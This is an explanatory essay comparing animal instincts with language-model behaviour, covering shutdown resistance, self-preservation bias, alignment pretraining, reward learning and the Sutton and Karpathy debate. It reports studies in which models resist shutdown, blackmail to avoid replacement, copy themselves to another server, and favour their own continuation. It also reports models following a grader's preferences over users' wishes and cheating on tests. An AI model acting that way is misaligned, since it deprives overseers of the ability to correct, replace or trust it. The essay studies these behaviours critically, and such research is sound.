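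A better control would describe the same rules without mentioning death, survival or feelings. The agents could be counters that leave the board when their number falls below zero. If the attacks stopped, the story probably caused them. If they continued, the model might have a survival drive, or it might just be treating high numbers as good, as they are in most games.

The study also does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because all eight models had gone through both. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the behaviour reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

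### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model might act to keep itself running. Each implies something different about when the behaviour should appear and what should stop it.

| Explanation | When the behaviour should appear | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The model imitates people or fictional machines | The prompt resembles a story about survival | A different role or kind of story, or different training text |
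| The model reasons that it must keep running to finish a task | Stopping would leave the task unfinished | Letting it finish first, or giving the task to a reliable successor |
| Rewards have made persistence a habit | The situation resembles training, even if stopping would cost nothing | Training that also rewards stopping |
| The instructions are ambiguous | Two instructions conflict | Saying clearly which one comes first |

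These explanations can all be true at once. For example, a model that has learned to persist may do so only when its instructions don't rule it out. An animal's survival instinct differs from all four, because a mouse needs no story, task or instruction to run from a looming disc.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, covers two studies of self-preservation and rates their combined evidence as weakly positive. It considers role-playing and instruction-following viable explanations for both.

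### Models that defend whichever system they are told they are

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's advice depends on the role it has. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing an AI system with one that scores up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the old system and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is

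(scenarios in which the model, as the old system, advises keeping it and, as the new one, advises switching) / (all scenarios)

The rate at which models favoured themselves in both roles ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40 percent in 13 of 23 models. Random answers would produce a rate of 25 percent, but they would favour the rival system in both roles just as often, which the models very rarely did. Biased models' answers cited the cost of switching when they played the old system, but dismissed that cost and called a small improvement a critical advantage when they played the new one. The bias was strongest when the two systems were nearly equal, and it shrank when the prompt described the replacement as a continuation of the old system.

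Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation, but note that "self" means only the identity that the prompt assigns. The same model defended the old system or argued for scrapping it, depending on which system it had been told it was. This looks more like a lawyer arguing for whichever client they are assigned than an animal protecting its own life. The result is evidence against a fixed drive to protect the model itself, though a model could still have a drive to protect whatever identity it takes on.

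Sonnet 4.5's low rate shows that the bias is not inevitable. Migliarini and colleagues credit safety training, but the released version of Sonnet 4.5 often recognised Anthropic's blackmail scenario as a test.

### Changing what the training text says about AI

If models imitate the machines they have read about, changing what they read should change their behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what that text included about AI.

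One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They removed about 9 percent of the pretraining text this way and replaced it by repeating text that remained. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly when facing high-stakes decisions, while the other's showed them behaving well, often after considering the harmful option and rejecting it. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

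The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. One action was harmful but would help with a wide range of goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents covered situations like about two thirds of these, and the researchers held back the rest to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

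| Training text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The increase from 45 to 51 percent is hard to interpret because guessing would give 50 percent, and the increase did not extend to the other questions. The fall to 9 percent is much stronger evidence, especially because the model did just as well on questions the documents had not covered. Adding stories about good machines had a larger effect than removing stories about bad ones.

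The difference persisted after post-training. When the models were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

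These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained each version only once. The rates also combine self-preservation with deception, flattery and other faults. Still, the experiment tested cause and effect directly, unlike the survival simulation. The models changed their choices substantially when about 1 percent of their text changed, whereas a mouse runs from the disc even if it has never seen a hawk.

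The experiment tested what models learn from writing about AI. All four models were also trained on many accounts of people trying to stay alive, so the experiment can't show how much of any survival instinct comes from those accounts. Removing them would be far harder, because survival is a common subject in history, fiction, medicine and the news.

Later work also changed what models read about their own shutdown, but during post-training. The training examples in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) show an assistant that treats its continued operation as a central value. When users mention replacing it, it proposes a delay or a review and points to what they would lose, such as unfinished work and its familiarity with them. The paper compares different forms and strengths of these arguments, so it mainly tests how best to teach such a value rather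 than whether models acquire one on their own.

### Surviving to finish the job

In a lecture in July 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it. He said it really did not want to be shut down. The science writer Amanda Gefter disputes this in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). She found in the transcripts that the prompt had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. The scenario then included a company email stating that the chatbot's replacement would not share this goal and describing how the chatbot could copy itself. Gefter compares chatbots to improvisers who go along with whatever scene they are given, and concludes that chatbots show no evidence of a will to survive.

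Hinton said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't behave this way. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them. She added that nobody worries that Sora, a program that generates videos, will try to avoid being switched off before it finishes a video.

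Mitchell is right that having a goal doesn't have to lead to an all-out effort to survive. But people fetching coffee do look before they cross the road, so a modest version of Hinton's argument holds for them. Sora is also a weaker comparison than it seems, because it produces a video and has no opportunity to interfere with its own shutdown, while an agent that can run programs may.

Gefter's criticism is strongest for experiments whose prompts required the model to pursue a goal no matter what, but it doesn't cover every experiment. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested models in fictional companies that planned to replace them, and most still resorted to blackmail when the prompt gave them no explicit goal and the replacement had the same priorities. Some models argued that their shutdown would be bad for the company, while others called self-preservation critical. According to the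 October review, the scenario offered harmful action as the only way to preserve a goal, which may have made the models treat the scenario as a problem to solve.

Even if Hinton is right, the survival he describes is a means to an end. A mouse flees a hawk without reasoning that it must stay alive to achieve its other goals.

### When the instructions are unclear

In other experiments, models learned partway through a task that they were about to be shut down, and some interfered with the shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several leading models did this, depending on the wording of the prompt.

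In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published an analysis of a similar setup, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had instructions both to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown, and its written reasoning suggested uncertainty about which mattered more. It complied immediately in 84 percent of runs. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000 in which it was also informed that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also stopped resisting.

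In a further test, the shutdown came only after the models had finished the maths, and all three complied every time. We would expect this if the task explained the earlier resistance, whether through unclear instructions or through reasoning about how to finish. A survival instinct should have led the models to resist even after the maths was done.

No failures in 1,000 runs means the true failure rate for that prompt is probably below 0.3 percent. This is weaker evidence about other prompts. Palisade Research, which ran the original experiments, found some resistance even after clarifying its instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than their own. They accept that models may have a mild preference for staying on, but think this setup is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

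Some researchers objected that a model may still recognise that staying on would help it, but give more weight to a clear instruction. Compliance doesn't rule this out, just as a soldier who obeys an order to advance may still be afraid. But fear would normally show in other ways, such as hesitation. Masumori and Ikegami counted sideways and backward moves near the poison. GPT-4o averaged 11 and usually refused to cross, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.2 and always crossed, so Sonnet 4's movements didn't show that it was overcoming a fear of death.

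In 89 percent of the runs where Gemini was told to allow the shutdown but didn't, its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. People in an escape room may similarly treat a warning not to touch something as a clue.

### Persistence as a habit

Reinforcement learning could produce the same behaviour without the model reasoning about survival. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), researchers at Palisade suggested that resistance to shutdown may partly come from training on maths and coding problems. A model rewarded for solving such problems might learn to get around obstacles, including attempts to stop it.

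Such a habit would resemble an instinct more closely than the other explanations do, because it could operate without a threat in the prompt or any reasoning about one. But the model would acquire it through its own training, much as a rat learns to press a lever. The habit would also serve success at tasks, so it would protect the model only when that helped the model succeed.

There is little evidence for this explanation. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. Migliarini and colleagues found that a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length had a self-preservation rate of 33 percent, compared with 77 percent for the standard version. That seems to count against the explanation, but the reasoning version had more opportunity to detect its inconsistency, and other models became less biased when they reasoned for longer. To separate the effects of reinforcement learning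 from those of longer reasoning, researchers could save copies of one model throughout its reinforcement learning and give them all the same shutdown test. If habit were responsible, later copies should resist shutdown more, even after finishing their task.

### Staying alive when nothing is wrong

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1966 that living things differ from everything else because they have to keep themselves going. Frank explains in *Why organisms are more than machines* that even the simplest cell works constantly to stay alive. Jaeger (2023) draws on similar ideas to argue that true agency is extremely unlikely to emerge in artificial systems. These arguments concern what a system is made for and how it maintains itself, so they don't settle whether a system could learn to behave in ways that protect it.

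Chatbots finish their answers by producing a special token that ends the computation, and they do this many times a day without any sign of putting it off. This may not be a fair test of a survival instinct, since the model's parameters remain on the company's computers after the answer ends. It isn't obvious whether a model's survival instinct would protect the current conversation, the parameters, or the character it is playing.

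Animals also look after themselves when they are in no danger, for example by eating before they starve and staying near their burrows. The October review notes that the studies it covers tested only responses to sudden, obvious threats, not subtler behaviour such as gathering resources or hiding abilities over a long period. If a model steadily did such things during unrelated work, with no mention of shutdown and no benefit to its task, the behaviour would be much harder to explain as role-play.

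## Is pretraining a substitute for evolution?

Pretraining gives a language model abilities before anyone uses it, much as evolution gives an animal abilities before it has learned anything. In the autumn of 2025, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy disagreed about how far this comparison holds, mainly in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's zebra

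In September, in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that language models mimic people and don't learn from experience. Training text shows a model what a person did in some situation, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Sutton also denied that predicting the next token is a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which token comes next. Once a model is in use, an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change its parameters, so it doesn't learn from the surprise.

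Patel objected that models often change their approach partway through a problem, and that reinforcement learning has given some of them the goal of getting maths problems right. Sutton accepted this for maths, where a program can compute the consequences of each step, but said that a learner has to discover from experience what its actions do in the physical world. He thought that anyone who understood squirrels, which don't go to school, would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

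Sutton said that animals never learn from examples of the correct action. Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear snakes from a film, but they are not a clear counterexample, because the film only taught them what to fear and they already knew how to grimace and retreat.

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Sutton on this point but not about where animals start. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. A reinforcement learning program with random starting parameters would begin by twitching the zebra's muscles at random and would make little progress. So animals are poor evidence that a learner can start from nothing. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on documents from the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to get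 a network to the point where it can learn by reward. He calls the result a ghost rather than an animal because it comes from imitating documents.

The zebra shows that evolution can supply a nearly finished skill in a species whose young may have to run from lions on their first day. It is weaker evidence about humans, who take about a year to walk. Karpathy suspects that much of what looks like learning in young animals is really the brain maturing, as with the mice that began to flee from the looming disc only some time after their eyes opened.

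### Does evolution supply knowledge or a way of learning?

In October, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objected to Karpathy that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so evolution must mostly supply an algorithm for acquiring knowledge. Pretraining supplies the knowledge itself, so the analogy between pretraining and evolution seems to fail.

Karpathy replied that pretraining does both. A model picks up facts and also develops internal mechanisms for dealing with new material. He mentioned experiments in which a network receives pairs of numbers that lie on a line, such as (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), and must complete (4, ?). The network answers 9 without any change to its parameters, and researchers found signs that it was internally running something like a small training procedure. Those networks had trained on number pairs, so the experiments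 don't show how much of this a chatbot does. Karpathy values such mechanisms more than the facts, and he thinks the facts may even hold models back. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

Patel's division is also too neat for animals. A mouse inherits a reaction to one kind of shape, which looks more like knowledge than a way of learning. The monkeys' readiness to connect snakes with alarm is partly knowledge and partly a way of learning.

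The order of events may matter more for fear. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel points out that evolution produced reward-seeking agents that can also imitate, whereas developers first built an imitator and then trained it with rewards. An animal has innate fear responses before it has many concepts, and learning connects the two, but a base model has a detailed concept of danger before training with rewards gives it anything to avoid.

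In the same essay, Patel argues that imitation is just reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and gets a reward based on how good the guess was. The math can be written that way, but this doesn't answer Sutton's objection, because in pretraining the model's guess doesn't affect which passage comes next.

### Where the two stood in 2026

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that researchers who loved human knowledge have tended to neglect learning. Javed doesn't object to any amount of pretraining, but he and Sutton both object to fixing the parameters afterward. Sutton calls language models an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, which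 he guesses is about a quarter of intelligence, though nobody has a way to measure it.

They plan to give every parameter its own learning rate, so that a new example changes only a few parameters and doesn't erase older knowledge. They also plan to keep adding small random parts to the network and test them through training. They hope to make this work within a couple of years. Sutton also expects people to copy experienced agents and let the copies keep learning, which no animal can do for its young.

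Karpathy changed his mind about what the ghosts can do. In October 2025 he said that AI agents didn't work. By January they were writing most of his code, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He was struck that they never tire or lose heart, even when a person would have given up long ago. This doesn't affect his account of where models come from. If anything, one would expect such persistence from something without an animal's reasons to save energy. The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* reports that he has worked on pretraining research at Anthropic since May.

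### What an animal learns dies with it

The AI researcher Quintin Pope had already compared evolution with AI training, but he did so to dispute the view that AI systems will leap suddenly in ability because humans did. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks.

An animal loses everything it has learned when it dies. It passes on only its genes, and selection changes the mix of genes slightly. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Human culture preserves a little of this learning. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

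The figure is only a very rough indication, because it assumes that one adjustment in a brain is worth as much as one round of natural selection, which nobody has established. The structural point holds without it, since every step of pretraining changes the same parameters that the finished model will use, and nothing is thrown away in between. On Pope's account, pretraining resembles an extremely long childhood more than it resembles evolution, which counts against Karpathy's nickname.

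In the October interview, Patel suggested that AI training gets the accumulation of culture without extra effort. Karpathy agreed that models read what humans have accumulated, but he saw no equivalent of a model writing a book that other models read and build on.

| | Evolution | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| What is selected | Animals that leave more surviving offspring | Parameter changes that improve the prediction of the next token |
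| What is stored | Up to 0.75 gigabytes of DNA, which guides the growth of a brain | The network's own parameters, about 140 gigabytes if there are 70 billion |
| How much passes on | The genes, but almost nothing the animal learned, except through culture | Everything the model has learned, in every copy |
| What failure costs | Sometimes death | A slightly higher loss and a small adjustment |

Pretraining also has a bottleneck, though a much wider one. Patel calculated that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room for only about 0.07 bits per token. Karpathy describes what remains as a hazy recollection of the internet. A pattern that thousands of writers share is much more likely to survive this compression than something one person wrote once, so common human fears have a better chance than rare ones.

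### A missed hawk and a wrong word

The difference in the consequences of failure probably matters most for fear. Suppose that one looming shadow in a hundred is a hawk, and that being caught is as bad for a mouse as a thousand needless sprints. Staying put is then as bad, on average, as 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 sprints, while running away takes only one. Selection will favour mice that run every time, even though 99 runs in 100 achieve nothing. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because a smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast is better than one that fails to go off in a fire.

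Now suppose a model trains on accurate reports of the same shadows. Its average loss is lowest, at about 0.06, when it gives "hawk" a probability of 1 percent. At 50 percent, the average loss would be about 0.69. This calculation leaves out what a hawk does to a mouse. A model may still give "hawk" too high a probability if people wrote about hawks more often than about harmless shadows, but that exaggeration comes from the writers, not from any harm to the model.

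In *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists fear, anger and disgust among the ready-made survival rules that evolution gave animals. He argues that animals needed all-round ability because failing at any task meant death, whereas a model loses nothing by failing to count the letters in a word, so its abilities are uneven. "Any task" is an exaggeration, since most predators fail in most of their hunts, but an animal does have to be tolerably good at eating, hiding and keeping warm all at once, and a model faces no such requirement. The strongest urges he attributes to models are to work out what task will earn a reward and to win the user's approval, and both come from training after the imitation stage.

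### What does a model have before it reads anything?

If pretraining is more like childhood than evolution, whatever is innate in a model must be there before pretraining begins. The candidates are the architecture, the tokeniser, the starting parameters and the training objective.

The architecture is the network's plan. Most language models are transformers, in which the computation for each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Even this much structure helps with some tasks. In 2024 Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas left the inner parameters of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the parts that convert tokens into numbers and back. The networks still learned to do simple arithmetic, recall items from a list and check whether brackets balanced.

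The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, stays fixed while the model trains, but it is not strictly prior to text, because developers build it by counting patterns in text. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair, so frequent words end up as one token and rare ones as several. Older chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few chunks rather than as separate letters, which is a more direct explanation than Karpathy's.

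The starting parameters are random, but even random networks have inductive biases. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues showed this in 2018 with small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules for such a network, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so if all were equally likely, the same rule would almost never come up twice. Yet when they repeatedly set the parameters at random, simple rules kept coming up. A network like this is therefore biased towards simple rules before any training, though the bias isn't specific to any subject.

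All this consists of a fairly short program, a list of tokens, and the seed for the random number generator. None of it has anything to do with predators, heights, or suffocation.

### The objective and the secret message

The training objective is the remaining candidate, and it leaves a mark on behaviour that researchers can measure. In "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text should be drawn towards likely text even when likelihood is irrelevant. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from those before it.)

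One test of GPT-4 used a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "snake" becomes "fanxr". The meaning of the message makes no difference to someone who follows the rule. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 percent when it was improbable. It also did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of two, which is no harder. People on internet forums have long used the 13-place shift to hide spoilers, so it is common in training text.

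Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. For two possible answers A and B,

(odds of A over B) = (how much likelier A is as text) × (how much better A fits the cipher)

Suppose the message says "The hiker saw a snare", and the model's shaky decoding favours "snare" over "snake" by 10 to 1. If "snake" is 50 times likelier than "snare" in that sentence, the combined odds are 50 × 1/10, or 5 to 1 for "snake", the wrong word. If more careful decoding favours "snare" by 1,000 to 1, "snare" wins by 20 to 1. Better decoding should therefore shrink the effect but not quite remove it.

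Later results fit this. In 2024, Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its decoding step by step, and its accuracy still ranged from 70 percent for probable answers to 26 percent for improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues then tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. It decoded 92 percent of the most probable messages correctly and 47 percent of the least probable, and it needed fewer tokens for the probable ones. Models have improved a great deal since, and a current one can write a program to decode the message, so these percentages are out of date. Models may still favour probable answers mainly where the evidence is weak and they have nothing to check their answers against.

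In one way, this pull towards the probable is the most instinct-like thing in a language model. Nobody taught it, it appears across unrelated tasks, and it can override a rule the model states correctly. But the training objective only creates a pull towards whatever is probable in the training text, so a model trained on text from a world where hikers mostly came across snares would make the opposite mistake.

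### Installing a bias before language

Developers can start a network from parameters that aren't random. In "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks" (2025), McCoy and Tom Griffiths gave a network a head start that works rather like an inherited one. They began with a prior, a rule for how plausible each possible language is before seeing any examples. The languages were artificial, such as the set AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on.

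They drew one language from the prior, let the network learn from a few of its strings, and tested it on others. Then they adjusted the network's starting parameters so that the same amount of learning would have worked better, and moved on to the next language. After 25,000 languages, the starting parameters predisposed the network to learn patterns of this kind. It then learned new artificial languages from a handful of examples about as well as a program that calculates with the prior explicitly. That program took between a minute and a week for each language, while the network took at most a few minutes.

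The gain on real language was much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths trained the prepared network and an ordinary one on more than eight million words of English that adults had spoken to children. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word, was about 19.8 for the ordinary network and 19.7 for the prepared one. The prepared network was also better with phrases nested inside other phrases.

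The procedure has the two levels that Pope describes in evolution, with short periods of learning inside a slower process that changes only the starting point. Pope doubts that this is an efficient way to build capable systems. He cites an earlier method of the same type that used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner learning. A later study removed most of that computing with little loss. The tiny gain on English is consistent with his doubt, since a good starting bias matters less when there is plenty of data.

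Michael Hu and colleagues got better results with a simpler method in "Between Circuits and Chomsky" (2025). They briefly trained transformers on strings of brackets before any English, a stage they call pre-pretraining. Every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, much as a subject has a verb that may come many words later. A model with a billion parameters then needed 33 percent fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as one trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, and it generalised better on grammar tests. Replacing the brackets with the same amount of extra English helped less. Parts of the network that formed during the bracket stage remained important for grammar afterwards, which suggests that the model was reusing what it had learned from the brackets.

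A researcher could try to install a readiness to fear snakes with the same methods, by inventing thousands of small worlds in which legless animals are dangerous more often than flowers are, and adjusting the starting parameters until a network learns the danger after one or two examples. Brackets can stand in for words in the case of grammar, because grammar is a matter of how symbols are arranged. But a fear of snakes has to attach to the concept of a snake, which the network doesn't have before pretraining. Turner raised the same difficulty about the genome. The researcher could tie the bias to the token for "snake", which exists from the start, but the model might then learn faster than usual only when a text names the snake, and not when it mentions "something that slid under the tent".

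## Can rewards, sensors or design give a model drives of its own?

A pretrained model already represents concepts such as snakes and danger, which a drive could attach to. Developers can then reward the model for acting in certain ways, connect it to cameras and robot bodies, or write something like a drive into its program.

### How reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers. For maths and programming, developers mostly use problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program scores each one 1 or 0, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failures less likely.

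One common method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. The advantage determines how strongly the procedure encourages or discourages an attempt. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the scores teach the model nothing about a problem if every attempt fails. Every score then equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The method adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

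These scores can carry information that the training text lacks. A score of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, which happens when the model solves the problem half the time. It carries about 0.14 bits if the model succeeds 2 percent of the time, and none if it never succeeds. If an agent's score depended on whether the snake in the unvisited valley was venomous, two identical models, one in each of the worlds with the same text, would receive different scores and start to differ. Scores in maths add less, because the axioms already imply the answers.

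### Does reward add abilities or bring them out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

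pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models could solve nearly every competition problem that their trained versions could. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read a base model's reasoning on 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reward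 makes a base model's good solutions more frequent but doesn't add new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did add some.

In "ProRL" (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion after training for longer. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it made. However, the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so it was not a plain base model.

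Results from 2026 have not settled the dispute. When Cai and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points. It rose by 9.8 points when they also showed the models 20 worked solutions in each round of training, all to problems at the edge of the models' ability. This supports Yue and colleagues, because the new solutions seem to have come from the worked solutions. But in a smaller study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), the same measure rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent with reward alone. Bangera and Gupta still think that reward only brings out existing knowledge, partly because the model's internal activity distinguished sound reasoning from mistakes about equally well throughout training. However, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample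 Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent, of attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 70 percent, the model solves the problem in 17 percent of attempts. Wang and colleagues call this a new ability, because the original model would seem unable to solve the problem. But with 256 attempts, the original model would have a 46 percent chance of solving it at least once, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it may have had the ability before training.

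The same arithmetic weakens another argument against new abilities. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an analysis in which training materially affected fewer than 3 percent of token positions, and the tokens it promoted were always among the base model's five most likely choices. A long solution can consist entirely of such tokens and still be too improbable for the base model ever to produce.

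There is more agreement that reward depends on skills the model already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine two skills only if it had first learned each of them well enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had learned the separate skills still made no progress on combined problems unless its earlier training had included some simple examples of them. Most of these experiments used small models and far less training than the leading companies use, so they may underestimate what reward can add.

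### Tendencies that reward leaves behind

The dispute matters less for drives than for abilities. Raising the frequency of a behaviour from 2 percent to 90 percent changes a model's disposition, even if the base model could already behave that way. For example, a base model can write as a reckless character or a timid one, and rewards can make either recklessness or timidity its normal behaviour.

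Rewards may produce a different tendency from the one developers wanted. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it.

Language models can learn a more general tendency to do whatever they predict will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

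The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, while the grader rewarded finishing the task. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and without safety training, broke the promise.

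| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the documents grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues also tested arbitrary preferences about programming style, such as using double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The results changed much less when the documents compared two parties other than the grader. This means training made o3's behaviour depend more on what it believed about the grader, and did not only teach it a particular style.

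The model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after researchers trained it to cheat on tests. However, the researchers do not regard reward-seeking as a fixed trait, because a model's reasoning may involve graders when it is programming but not in ordinary conversation. Models also sometimes recognise such experiments as tests.

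The evaluation organisation METR investigated OpenAI agents that hacked another company during a test, and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

It is less clear how far such tendencies spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar tasks, but otherwise its character barely changed. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat became more broadly harmful, but they had also trained on documents about cheating. Those documents might explain some of the difference, since text can connect cheating with a whole kind of character, just as it connects old bird names with the 19th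 century.

The agent that runs past the coin resembles an animal with an instinct more than o3 does. Its habit came from past rewards and continues when it no longer achieves anything, much as a mouse runs from a disc on a screen. The later version of o3 mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, more like an employee who has learned what the boss wants. This behaviour could still serve a drive if o3 pursues the grader's approval for its own sake, but the experiment does not rule out that o3 pursues approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its parameters.

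### What a camera or a robot body adds

Sensors reduce a model's dependence on what people chose to write down. In 2025, Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict hidden parts of a scene. After further training, without rewards, on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, the model could plan how a robot should pick up and put down objects in two laboratories it had not seen in training.

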